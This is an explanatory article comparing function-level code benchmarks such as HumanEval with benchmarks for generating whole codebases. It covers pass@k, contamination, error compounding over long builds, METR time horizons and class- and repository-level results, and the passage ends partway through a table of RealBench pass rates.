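# Benchmarks for generating whole codebases from system-design prompts, and what function-level tests such as HumanEval leave out

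## What a function-level benchmark asks, and what a whole-codebase benchmark asks

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In a function-level benchmark, each task is to write one self-contained function, often only a few lines long. The function is graded with unit tests, automatic checks that call it with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In a whole-codebase benchmark, the model is given an empty folder and a description of a complete piece of software, such as a service that shortens web addresses, and must write a working program spread over many files.

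### HumanEval

The best-known function-level benchmark is HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. Each of its 164 problems gives the model a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a short description in English, usually with an example or two), and the model writes the body. The body counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. The team wrote every problem by hand because Codex had been trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises were already available.

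One HumanEval problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers at even positions, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, since 5 and 7 are odd and are at positions 0 and 2. A correct function body fits on one line. The largest Codex model got it right in about 17% of single attempts. Its success rate was 90% on a function that adds one to every number in a list, and 0.5% on one that undoes a simple letter-rotating code. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to easy software interview questions.

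A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy score. HumanEval's measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests of a problem. The evaluator draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, counts the c samples that pass, and computes

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]

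where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a problem and 5 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. For pass@5, there are 15,504 ways to pick five attempts from the twenty, and 3,003 of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3,003/15,504, about 0.81. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ gives 0.76, and is too low on average.

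Raising k raises the score, sometimes by a lot. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when only one of 100 samples had to pass. Getting the second result in practice requires already having the tests to pick out a correct sample. When Chen and colleagues submitted the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%, which is closer to what a user without tests would get. For systems that need to work every time, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A system that succeeds three times in four passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

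Chen and colleagues could afford to draw 200 samples per problem because the functions are short. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes this in arguing that the method does not carry over to long tasks. In *Zero2Repo*, a benchmark of 17 complete software projects, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that running the best system once on every task cost $80.57 in total, so 200 runs would cost about $16,000. They ran each system once per task, which makes their scores more subject to chance.

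### Where HumanEval stands now

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt in 2021. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) estimate that by August 2026 frontier models scored at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short tasks from Google. This is a consensus estimate, because no single published number exists for the newest models. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight problems. Michels and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors on the two benchmarks to faults in the datasets.

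Scores this high are a poor way to rank models. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of the company's results, lists o4-mini at 99.3% and the larger o3 at 88.4%, both on their high reasoning settings, although o3 did better on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI doesn't explain o3's lower score, but it cautions that evaluations are sensitive to prompting. Formatting can also affect scores. In the tests behind *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), several models wrote functions that were correct except for stray characters that Python rejects, and the evaluators had to remove these before running the code. A gap of a few points near the top may therefore have little to do with programming ability, even before considering weak tests and the chance that models have seen the answers.

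The leading laboratories have largely stopped treating HumanEval scores as informative. OpenAI stopped adding models to its table of benchmark results in July 2025, though this applied to the table's other benchmarks too. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which surveys the field every year, has also changed its coverage. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave HumanEval its own section, while the software part of its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections on SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench instead.

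Researchers still use HumanEval to compare smaller open models, as in the EngGPT2 comparison, and to run controlled experiments. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares 1,968 solutions to HumanEval problems, which the same models produced in different arrangements. Fixed descriptions and tests are useful in such experiments, regardless of how frontier models score.

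### From an interview question to a codebase

Companies also ask programmers larger questions, in system-design interviews. The candidate gets a deliberately loose request, such as "design a chat service" or "design a service that shortens web addresses", and has perhaps an hour to answer. A good candidate asks what the service must do (create a short link, redirect visitors, count clicks, let old links expire), estimates the traffic, chooses how to store the data, and sketches the main parts and what passes between them. Many different designs would be acceptable, and the result is usually a diagram with supporting arguments rather than a program.

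A whole-codebase benchmark can give the model a loose request for a complete program. This system-design prompt lists the required features, and the model must write all the files. *L2MAC* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces a benchmark of such tasks. Other benchmarks use a long specification instead. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which tests models on writing complete Python libraries, the task documents average nearly 19,000 tokens (word fragments), while a HumanEval docstring is a few lines long.

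The additional decisions matter more than the additional length. In HumanEval, the signature specifies the function's name, inputs and outputs. For the link shortener, the model has to decide how to divide the program into files, such as one that stores the links, one that generates the short codes and one that answers web requests, and which functions each file offers to the others. These boundaries are the program's interfaces, and a poor choice early on makes everything afterwards harder.

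The files must then be consistent with one another. Suppose the storage file returns an empty value for an unknown link, but the web file is written to handle an error instead. Both files can pass their own unit tests, and the service will still crash when someone requests an unknown link. A benchmark that grades one function at a time cannot contain this kind of fault, because the fault requires two files. Yang and colleagues count using error messages to find and fix such failures among the main differences between delivering a project and writing a correct function.

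HumanEval problems need little beyond the Python language, but a web service depends on compatible versions of third-party packages and needs instructions for building and starting it. Zero2Repo's grading software copies the finished folder to a clean machine without a network connection and does not supply anything that is missing.

Plans also turn out to be wrong. If the model implements click counting last, that feature may require a different storage format from the one it chose first, and the model then has to rewrite the storage file and any code that relies on it. Holt and colleagues argue that a system that can only add new text to its memory cannot recover from this, because every early mistake becomes permanent. They also point out that a change made for a late feature can break an earlier one, so the system has to recheck old features after each revision.

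Finally, a model building a codebase has to decide for itself when it is finished, which means judging whether every requested feature is present and working. With HumanEval, the evaluation software stopped Codex as soon as it began a second function or a class. *NL2Repo-Bench* lists stopping too early, out of overconfidence, among the typical failures of the systems it tested in 2025. The opposite failure also occurs. Of the 306 runs that Yang and colleagues collected in autumn 2026, 28 reached the two-hour limit, and another 19 ended without the system submitting its work.

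### Generation, completion and repair

Whole-codebase generation means starting from an empty folder. Its scores often appear beside those for other tasks that involve large programs. In completion tasks, most of the project exists and the model fills a gap. For example, *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) removed the bodies of 980 functions from 11 real projects and asked models to write them back, with one function per problem. Some benchmarks fall between completion and whole-codebase generation. Commit0, for instance, asks for an entire library but provides a skeleton that includes the function signatures.

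A repair task starts with a complete program that has something wrong with it. The standard example, SWE-bench, uses resolved issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code to resolve each one itself. A change passes only if the tests that failed before it now pass and the tests that passed before it still do.

Repair can be very difficult, but somebody else has already chosen the architecture, the dependencies and the build system. This distinction shows up in current results. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores as of November 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They score 96.0 and 96.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, and 75.3 and 56.8 on NL2Repo-Bench. The drop from 96 to 75 is not very informative, because SWE-bench Verified counts issues resolved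 and NL2Repo-Bench averages the share of tests passed. The gap between the models is more informative, since it grows from 0.2 points to 18.5. Some of that may be a ceiling effect, as a test on which every model scores 96 has little room to separate them. Either way, a buyer could not have used the repair scores to tell which of the two builds better software from scratch.

### Agents, hidden tests and contamination

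Codex in 2021 produced its function in one go. The systems that attempt whole codebases are coding agents: language models that run in a loop, with tools for reading files, writing them and executing code, so that the model can see an error message and try again. The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, the instructions, the memory and the budget of time or money. (Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, the separate software that hands out tasks and grades the results.)

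A coding agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. It solved 15 of 17 tasks in OpenAI's own harness, which is also named Codex, and 12 in OpenCode. Each pairing had only one run per task, so chance may account for part of the gap.

HumanEval and SWE-bench both use hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works, to keep it from writing code that satisfies only those particular checks. But hidden tests can also require something the task description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. OpenAI judged that 35.5% of them had tests so closely tied to one solution that they rejected other correct ones. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description,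 so a valid fix without a function of that name failed immediately.

A system-design prompt leaves the names and interfaces to the model, so a test written in advance cannot know which functions to call. This is close to the central problem in grading whole codebases. The benchmark's designer can fix the interface beforehand, as Zero2Repo does with a document that lists every name and command the tests will use, but this takes some of the design work away from the model. Alternatively, the designer can leave the interface open and find another way to grade.

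A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. The model may then be recalling an answer when it seems to be solving the problem. OpenAI found clear signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public projects. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the human-written fix, including line numbers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also recalled fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that others do the same.

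A model asked to build a well-known program from an empty folder may still have seen that program in training. Yang and colleagues deliberately took their first 11 tasks from popular projects that were very probably in models' training data, to see whether agents could rebuild something familiar. They changed the names before release, but a model may still recognise a project from what it does. They expect higher scores on these tasks than on unfamiliar software.

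## The theoretical argument: how small error rates grow over a long build

Suppose that building a program takes n steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that the program works only if every step succeeds. The program then works with probability p^n. If p is 0.99 and there are 200 steps, that probability is about 13%. For a 50% chance over 200 steps, p must be about 0.9965.

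At an error rate of 1% per step, a 200-step run contains two errors on average, so error-free runs are uncommon. At 0.35%, the average falls to 0.7, and about half of runs have no errors.

The gap between 99% and 99.65% amounts to about one of HumanEval's 164 problems. That is too small to detect reliably on a benchmark where leading models score 95% or more and most of the remaining failures come from faulty problems. Over 200 steps, though, a builder that gets each step right 99% of the time usually fails, while one at 99.65% succeeds about half the time.

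Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for length. The number of steps at which the chance of success drops to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 200 steps | Steps at which the odds fall to even |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 99% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 37% | 139 |
| 99.8% | 67% | 347 |
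| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% does this, and so does the smaller increase from 99.5% to 99.75%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tasks can appear to level off while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

### Catching and fixing mistakes

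Programmers rarely get every step right the first time. They run the program, see what breaks and fix it. If a builder catches and fixes a share r of its errors, a step fails for good only when it goes wrong and the repair doesn't happen, so the effective success rate per step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99 and a fraction r = 0.8 of errors are repaired, the effective success rate per step is 0.998, the same as if a fifth as many errors were made. The chance of completing 200 steps rises from 13% to about 67%.

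This can reverse a ranking. A builder that gets 99.5% of steps right but never repairs anything would score higher than that builder on a test that allows one attempt per function, yet it would complete only 37% of the 200-step builds. HumanEval in its original form could not have revealed the difference, because Codex wrote each function without running it. Drawing more samples, as pass@k does, gives the model more first attempts but no chance to correct them.

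The value of r depends on the kind of error. If a link shortener is missing a package, it fails at startup, and the error message usually names the package. If expired links still redirect visitors, nothing crashes, and the builder finds the fault only by testing for it. A repair can also break a working feature, as Holt and colleagues point out, and the formula has no term for that.

Some evidence suggests that r has risen. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of failed runs, including 31 by a version of GPT-4. They observed that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. The agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

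### Where the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues offer the p^n formula as an illustration, and real builds depart from it in several ways, one of which is that errors cluster. If a model gets 99.9% of steps right on the half of projects that are familiar to it and 98.1% on the unfamiliar half, its average is 99%. It would complete 82% of the familiar 200-step projects and 2% of the unfamiliar ones, or 42% overall, while the formula gives 13% for a step accuracy of 99%. Using an average step accuracy in the formula therefore underestimates the completion rate when projects differ in difficulty.

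Errors also differ in how much damage they do. A misspelt label in the last file of a link shortener spoils one page, while a wrong storage format affects every file that uses it. The formula counts each as one failed step. It describes the full-pass rate, where a single misspelt label can make the whole build count as a failure, but it is little help in estimating the test pass rate, which the label would barely change.

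Step accuracy may also change during the work. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words arrive in order and the dictionary is in the prompt, so the task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and answered without writing out any reasoning.

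All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both had done equally well on the first step.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The growing text might have been harder to handle, or the model's own mistakes might have led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.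 They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of errors makes another error more likely. Larger models were no less prone to it.

Models that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning and could execute many more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, failed at four steps, while the reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Under the p^n formula, a difference in per-step accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce the fivefold gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.

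The models tested date from 2025, and keeping a running total is very different from programming. The experiment gave the models a plan, which a system-design prompt leaves them to work out, and it gave them no error messages to learn from. It still shows that a high score on one step is weak evidence of how well a model will do over a hundred such steps, even when the steps don't get harder.

Making a task longer can also lower accuracy on its opening steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, with a preregistered analysis. The models did each instance of an artificial task with individually checkable steps at two lengths, one twice the other. Average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. Longer data lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, though on one model they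 added only 144 tokens. When Zhao kept the lists the same and only asked for more steps, the estimated effect was small on that model and clearer on the other. If codebases behave similarly, the p measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones.

### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

It is hard to say how many steps go into a chat service. METR avoids the problem by measuring the length of a task in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent several times on every task and fits the curve

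chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. In survival analysis, the hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among whatever has survived until then. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, which is therefore a half-life. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

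The constant-hazard model also predicts how much the time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio closer to a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Overall, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two.

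Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing their errors, though Ord noted that mixing testers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

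Ord has since changed his mind about the agents. As Zhao recounts, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a hazard that falls over time. The estimates were about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord then wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

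Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion either. As with familiar and unfamiliar projects, if every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the combined curve flattens at long durations, just as it would if the hazard fell within each task. When Zhao simulated such data, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. More generally, if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same METR curve. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so their data largely fall in this ambiguous range.

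METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for AI agents. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. Within this range, which task GPT-5 faced predicted its success better than the task's length did.

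Repeated runs can in principle distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao proves that, under certain conditions, we can tell whether the hazard rises or falls by comparing how often an agent succeeds once on a task with how often it succeeds twice on the same task. One condition is that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only that hour. In Zhao's experiments, the equivalent condition did not hold for the artificial task.

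### METR's latest figures

METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at 196 days. If a 40-hour horizon were a true half-life, the same agent would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

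Estimates of individual models' horizons are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks, and that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

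By the middle of the year, METR was also running out of hard tasks. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The November update added much longer tasks.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

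A 40-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's human testers also come to each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

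### Which builds the theory describes

A function-level score is no substitute for p in the p^n formula. With a 95% HumanEval score as p and a codebase of 200 functions, the formula gives about a 0.004% chance of getting every function right, yet GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 projects in Zero2Repo. The agent could run its code and fix what failed, and most of the missing 5% on HumanEval reflects faults in the benchmark.

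The number of steps, n, has no agreed value either. A step might be a line, a function or a design decision, and 200 steps at 99% give the same overall success rate as 100 steps at 98.01%. Human time is easier to measure, but it has no simple relation to the number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

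How much the parts depend on one another also matters. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. A codebase of unrelated utilities is closer to many short tasks, while a chat service whose login, storage and message delivery all rely on one another is closer to a single long one.

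Some of the work also has no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in its November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A system-design prompt involves both work that can be checked automatically and work that can't. Running the program shows whether a short link redirects, but someone has to judge whether the architecture will cope with next year's features, and an agent cannot repair a fault that no check reveals.

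Evidence from real workplaces suggests much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use with METR-style horizons, which are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The companies' tasks may include some that no agent could have completed. Even so, a horizon from one set of tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on another set.

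Zhao's experiments suggest a more direct test for codebases. A benchmark could have an agent build a link shortener with five features, then one with the same five and five more, and compare how often the shared features work. If they fail more often in the larger program, the extra length has made the same work harder. Repeating each build several times would show whether the failures are spread across all projects or concentrated in a few that the agent never gets right.

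## Experiments that test the same models on functions, classes and repositories

Testing whether size alone makes coding harder would require changing only the length of the task while keeping the model, the tests and the kind of program the same. Some published experiments come close to this by comparing the same models' scores on short and long tasks, or on one task with different amounts of help. In the main comparisons, the models write code without running it, so the results don't measure how well a coding agent can repair its own mistakes.

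### Thin tests

Most of these comparisons start from HumanEval, whose scores are too high because each problem has only a few tests and some wrong functions pass them. For example, if a function has to sort a list and none of the test lists contains the same number twice, a solution that removes duplicates counts as correct.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. HumanEval+ adds these tests to the HumanEval problems. Two papers give different figures for how far scores fell. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, gives a drop of up to 15% across 14 models, while Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, cite a range of 19.3% to 28.9%.

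*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores for 24 models. Scores are on average 6.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval+, with individual drops ranging from 3.1 to 11 points, and some rankings change as a result. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Yi-Coder-9B scored higher than that of OpenCoder-8B on HumanEval (85.4% to 83.5%) but lower on HumanEval+ (74.4% to 78.7%).

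### Two linked functions

Yu and colleagues tested the smallest step up in size, from one function to two, by pairing each HumanEval problem with a harder one. The model must solve the original problem and then use its own solution to solve the harder one. For example, if the original task is to find the largest number in a list, the harder one might be to sort several lists by their largest numbers. DeepSeek-V2.5 drafted the new problems, solutions and test inputs, and people corrected them. Only 64% of the draft solutions worked in the first round.

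| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 86.0% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9% | 60.4% | 61.6% | 67.1% |

(Yu and colleagues also give o1-mini's HumanEval score as 96.2%.)

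If the second function were as hard as the first and errors were independent, GPT-4o would solve about 81% of the pairs, but it solved 75%. The same calculation gives 95% for o1-mini, which solved 76%. The second problems are harder by design, so the drop reflects both a longer task and a more difficult one. The format also matters, since seeing one worked example raised o1-mini's score by 8.6 points.

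These models date from 2024, but their results are still relevant to contamination, the other fault that can inflate HumanEval scores at any task length. HumanEval's problems and reference solutions have been public since 2021, so a model may have seen them in training. Extra tests don't detect this, because a memorised correct answer passes them too. Most developers keep their training data secret, so it is also hard to estimate how many points contamination adds.

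Instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score by 26.8 points on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which has the same problems, but by only 8.5 points on HumanEval Pro. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps less with complex tasks. The pattern would look much the same if the tuning data had contained HumanEval problems or close copies of them. With a worked example in the prompt, the gain on HumanEval Pro rises to 13.4 points, so some of the difference comes from unfamiliarity with the format. The scores alone don't show how much of the rest is due to contamination.

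### From methods to classes

A class is a group of functions, called methods, that share stored data. In a vending-machine class, the method that accepts coins changes the balance, and the method that sells drinks reads it. Class-level benchmarks usually give the model a skeleton with the name, inputs and description of every method, so most of the design is already done when the model starts writing the method bodies.

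ClassEval, the first of these benchmarks, dates from 2023 and contains 100 Python classes, which took about 500 hours to write by hand. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Class Level Code Generation* reports that all 11 models tested did much worse on classes than on single methods. The GPT models still scored highest, but the order of the others changed.

Those models are now several generations old. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 300 larger classes, built by merging classes from GitHub projects that had appeared since January 2025. The best model, Qwen3-480B, got 84.2% of individual methods right but only 45.6% of whole classes. Chen, Xie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing individual methods to keeping them consistent with one another.

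The gap between those two figures is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a large gap between method and class scores would exist even if the methods were unrelated. The classes average about 9.3 methods, so at 84.2% per method, the p^n formula predicts that only about 20% of classes would be entirely correct. The model got more than twice that share right, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain classes.

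Comparing different ways to write the same classes provides better evidence. In one arrangement, the model wrote each method without seeing the others, and software assembled them. Qwen3-480B's success rate on whole classes fell from 45.6% to 13.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 44.7% to 1.3%. The models, tasks and tests were the same, so the likely cause is that the methods depended on one another. The assembly itself may have caused some of the drop, since only 8% of Gemini's individual methods passed in this arrangement.

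Chen, Xie and colleagues also had three annotators examine 500 partly correct classes. The annotators attributed 56.2% of the failures to wrong logic, 38% to broken dependencies and 0.6% to syntax errors. In one class, the code stored a session identifier under one name and a method looked for it under a slightly different name, a mistake that a syntax checker would not catch.

The order in which a model wrote a class's methods also affected its score. When GPT-5.1 wrote each class in one go, it scored 27.9%, the lowest of the five models. When it started with the methods that others relied on, it scored 37.3%. Language models wrote the tests and reference solutions for ClassEval-Pro, which makes all of these figures somewhat less certain.

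Rahman and colleagues instead varied the source of the classes. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, the 100 ClassEval tasks and 400 classes from open-source projects. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on ClassEval and 25–34% on the real classes. The real classes had more lines of code but fewer methods, averaging between 2.5 and 3.7 compared with about 5 in ClassEval, so the number of methods cannot explain the lower scores.

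Familiarity with the code made little difference in this experiment. Half of the real classes came from a collection that developers often use to train models, and the other half came from projects that began after the models' training data ended. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves, and the difference for the seventh was negligible. However, the collection consists of individual functions, so the models may never have seen the complete classes.

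The tests are a weaker part of the study. A program called Pynguin generated them from the original code, and Rahman and colleagues caution that they may not check what each class was supposed to do. They covered 93% of the branches in ClassEval's code but only 59% in the real classes. Most of the gap in the models' scores remained after adjusting for this difference and for the complexity of the code. The study could not rule out that the gap arose because the models never saw the projects the classes came from, whereas a programmer joining such a project would read the surrounding code first.

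### Functions inside existing projects

REPOCOD, the benchmark of 980 functions removed from 11 projects, supplies surrounding code. In 2024, Liang and colleagues tested ten models on it. GPT-4o did best, solving 27.35% of the tasks, compared with about 90% on HumanEval.

The tasks fall into three groups, based on how much of the project the original function used. In 257 tasks the function called code in other files, in 316 it called only code in its own file, and in 407 it needed nothing else from the project. All ten models did worst on the tasks where the function called code in other files.

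But the need for context explains only part of the drop from HumanEval. In the experiment that compared these groups, GPT-4o solved 265 tasks in total, so its success rate on the 407 self-contained functions was at most 65%. The functions themselves were harder, and GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of those whose original version was longer than 232 tokens. The grading was also stricter, with an average of 313 tests per function.

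Scores depended heavily on how the model received its context. GPT-4o solved 35.7% of tasks when a search tool found all the project functions they required, but only 14.6% when it found none. DeepSeek-V2.5 solved 18.5% of all tasks with keyword search and 27% when it got the rest of the file instead. Modern coding agents search the project themselves, so these results partly measure a limitation that no longer applies. On SWE-bench Verified, which also uses real projects, leading agents now score about 96%.

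Success rates on functions from real projects also depend on which functions are chosen, even for models of the same period. On *DevEval*, another 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 solved 53% of 1,825 tasks from 115 repositories.

### Whole repositories from a design

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has 61 tasks that require a model to write an entire Python repository, based on GitHub projects published after December 2024. The model receives written requirements, a package diagram showing the program's main parts and their dependencies, and a class diagram listing the classes with their methods and stored data. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, made one attempt each, either writing everything at once or going file by file.

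| Size of original repository | Average number of files | Functions and methods that need no other code | Test pass rate, all at once | Test pass rate, file by file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 lines | 2.9 | 71% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 500–1,000 lines | 6.2 | 37% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000–2,000 lines | 3.6 | 45% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Over 2,000 lines | 22.6 | 26% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

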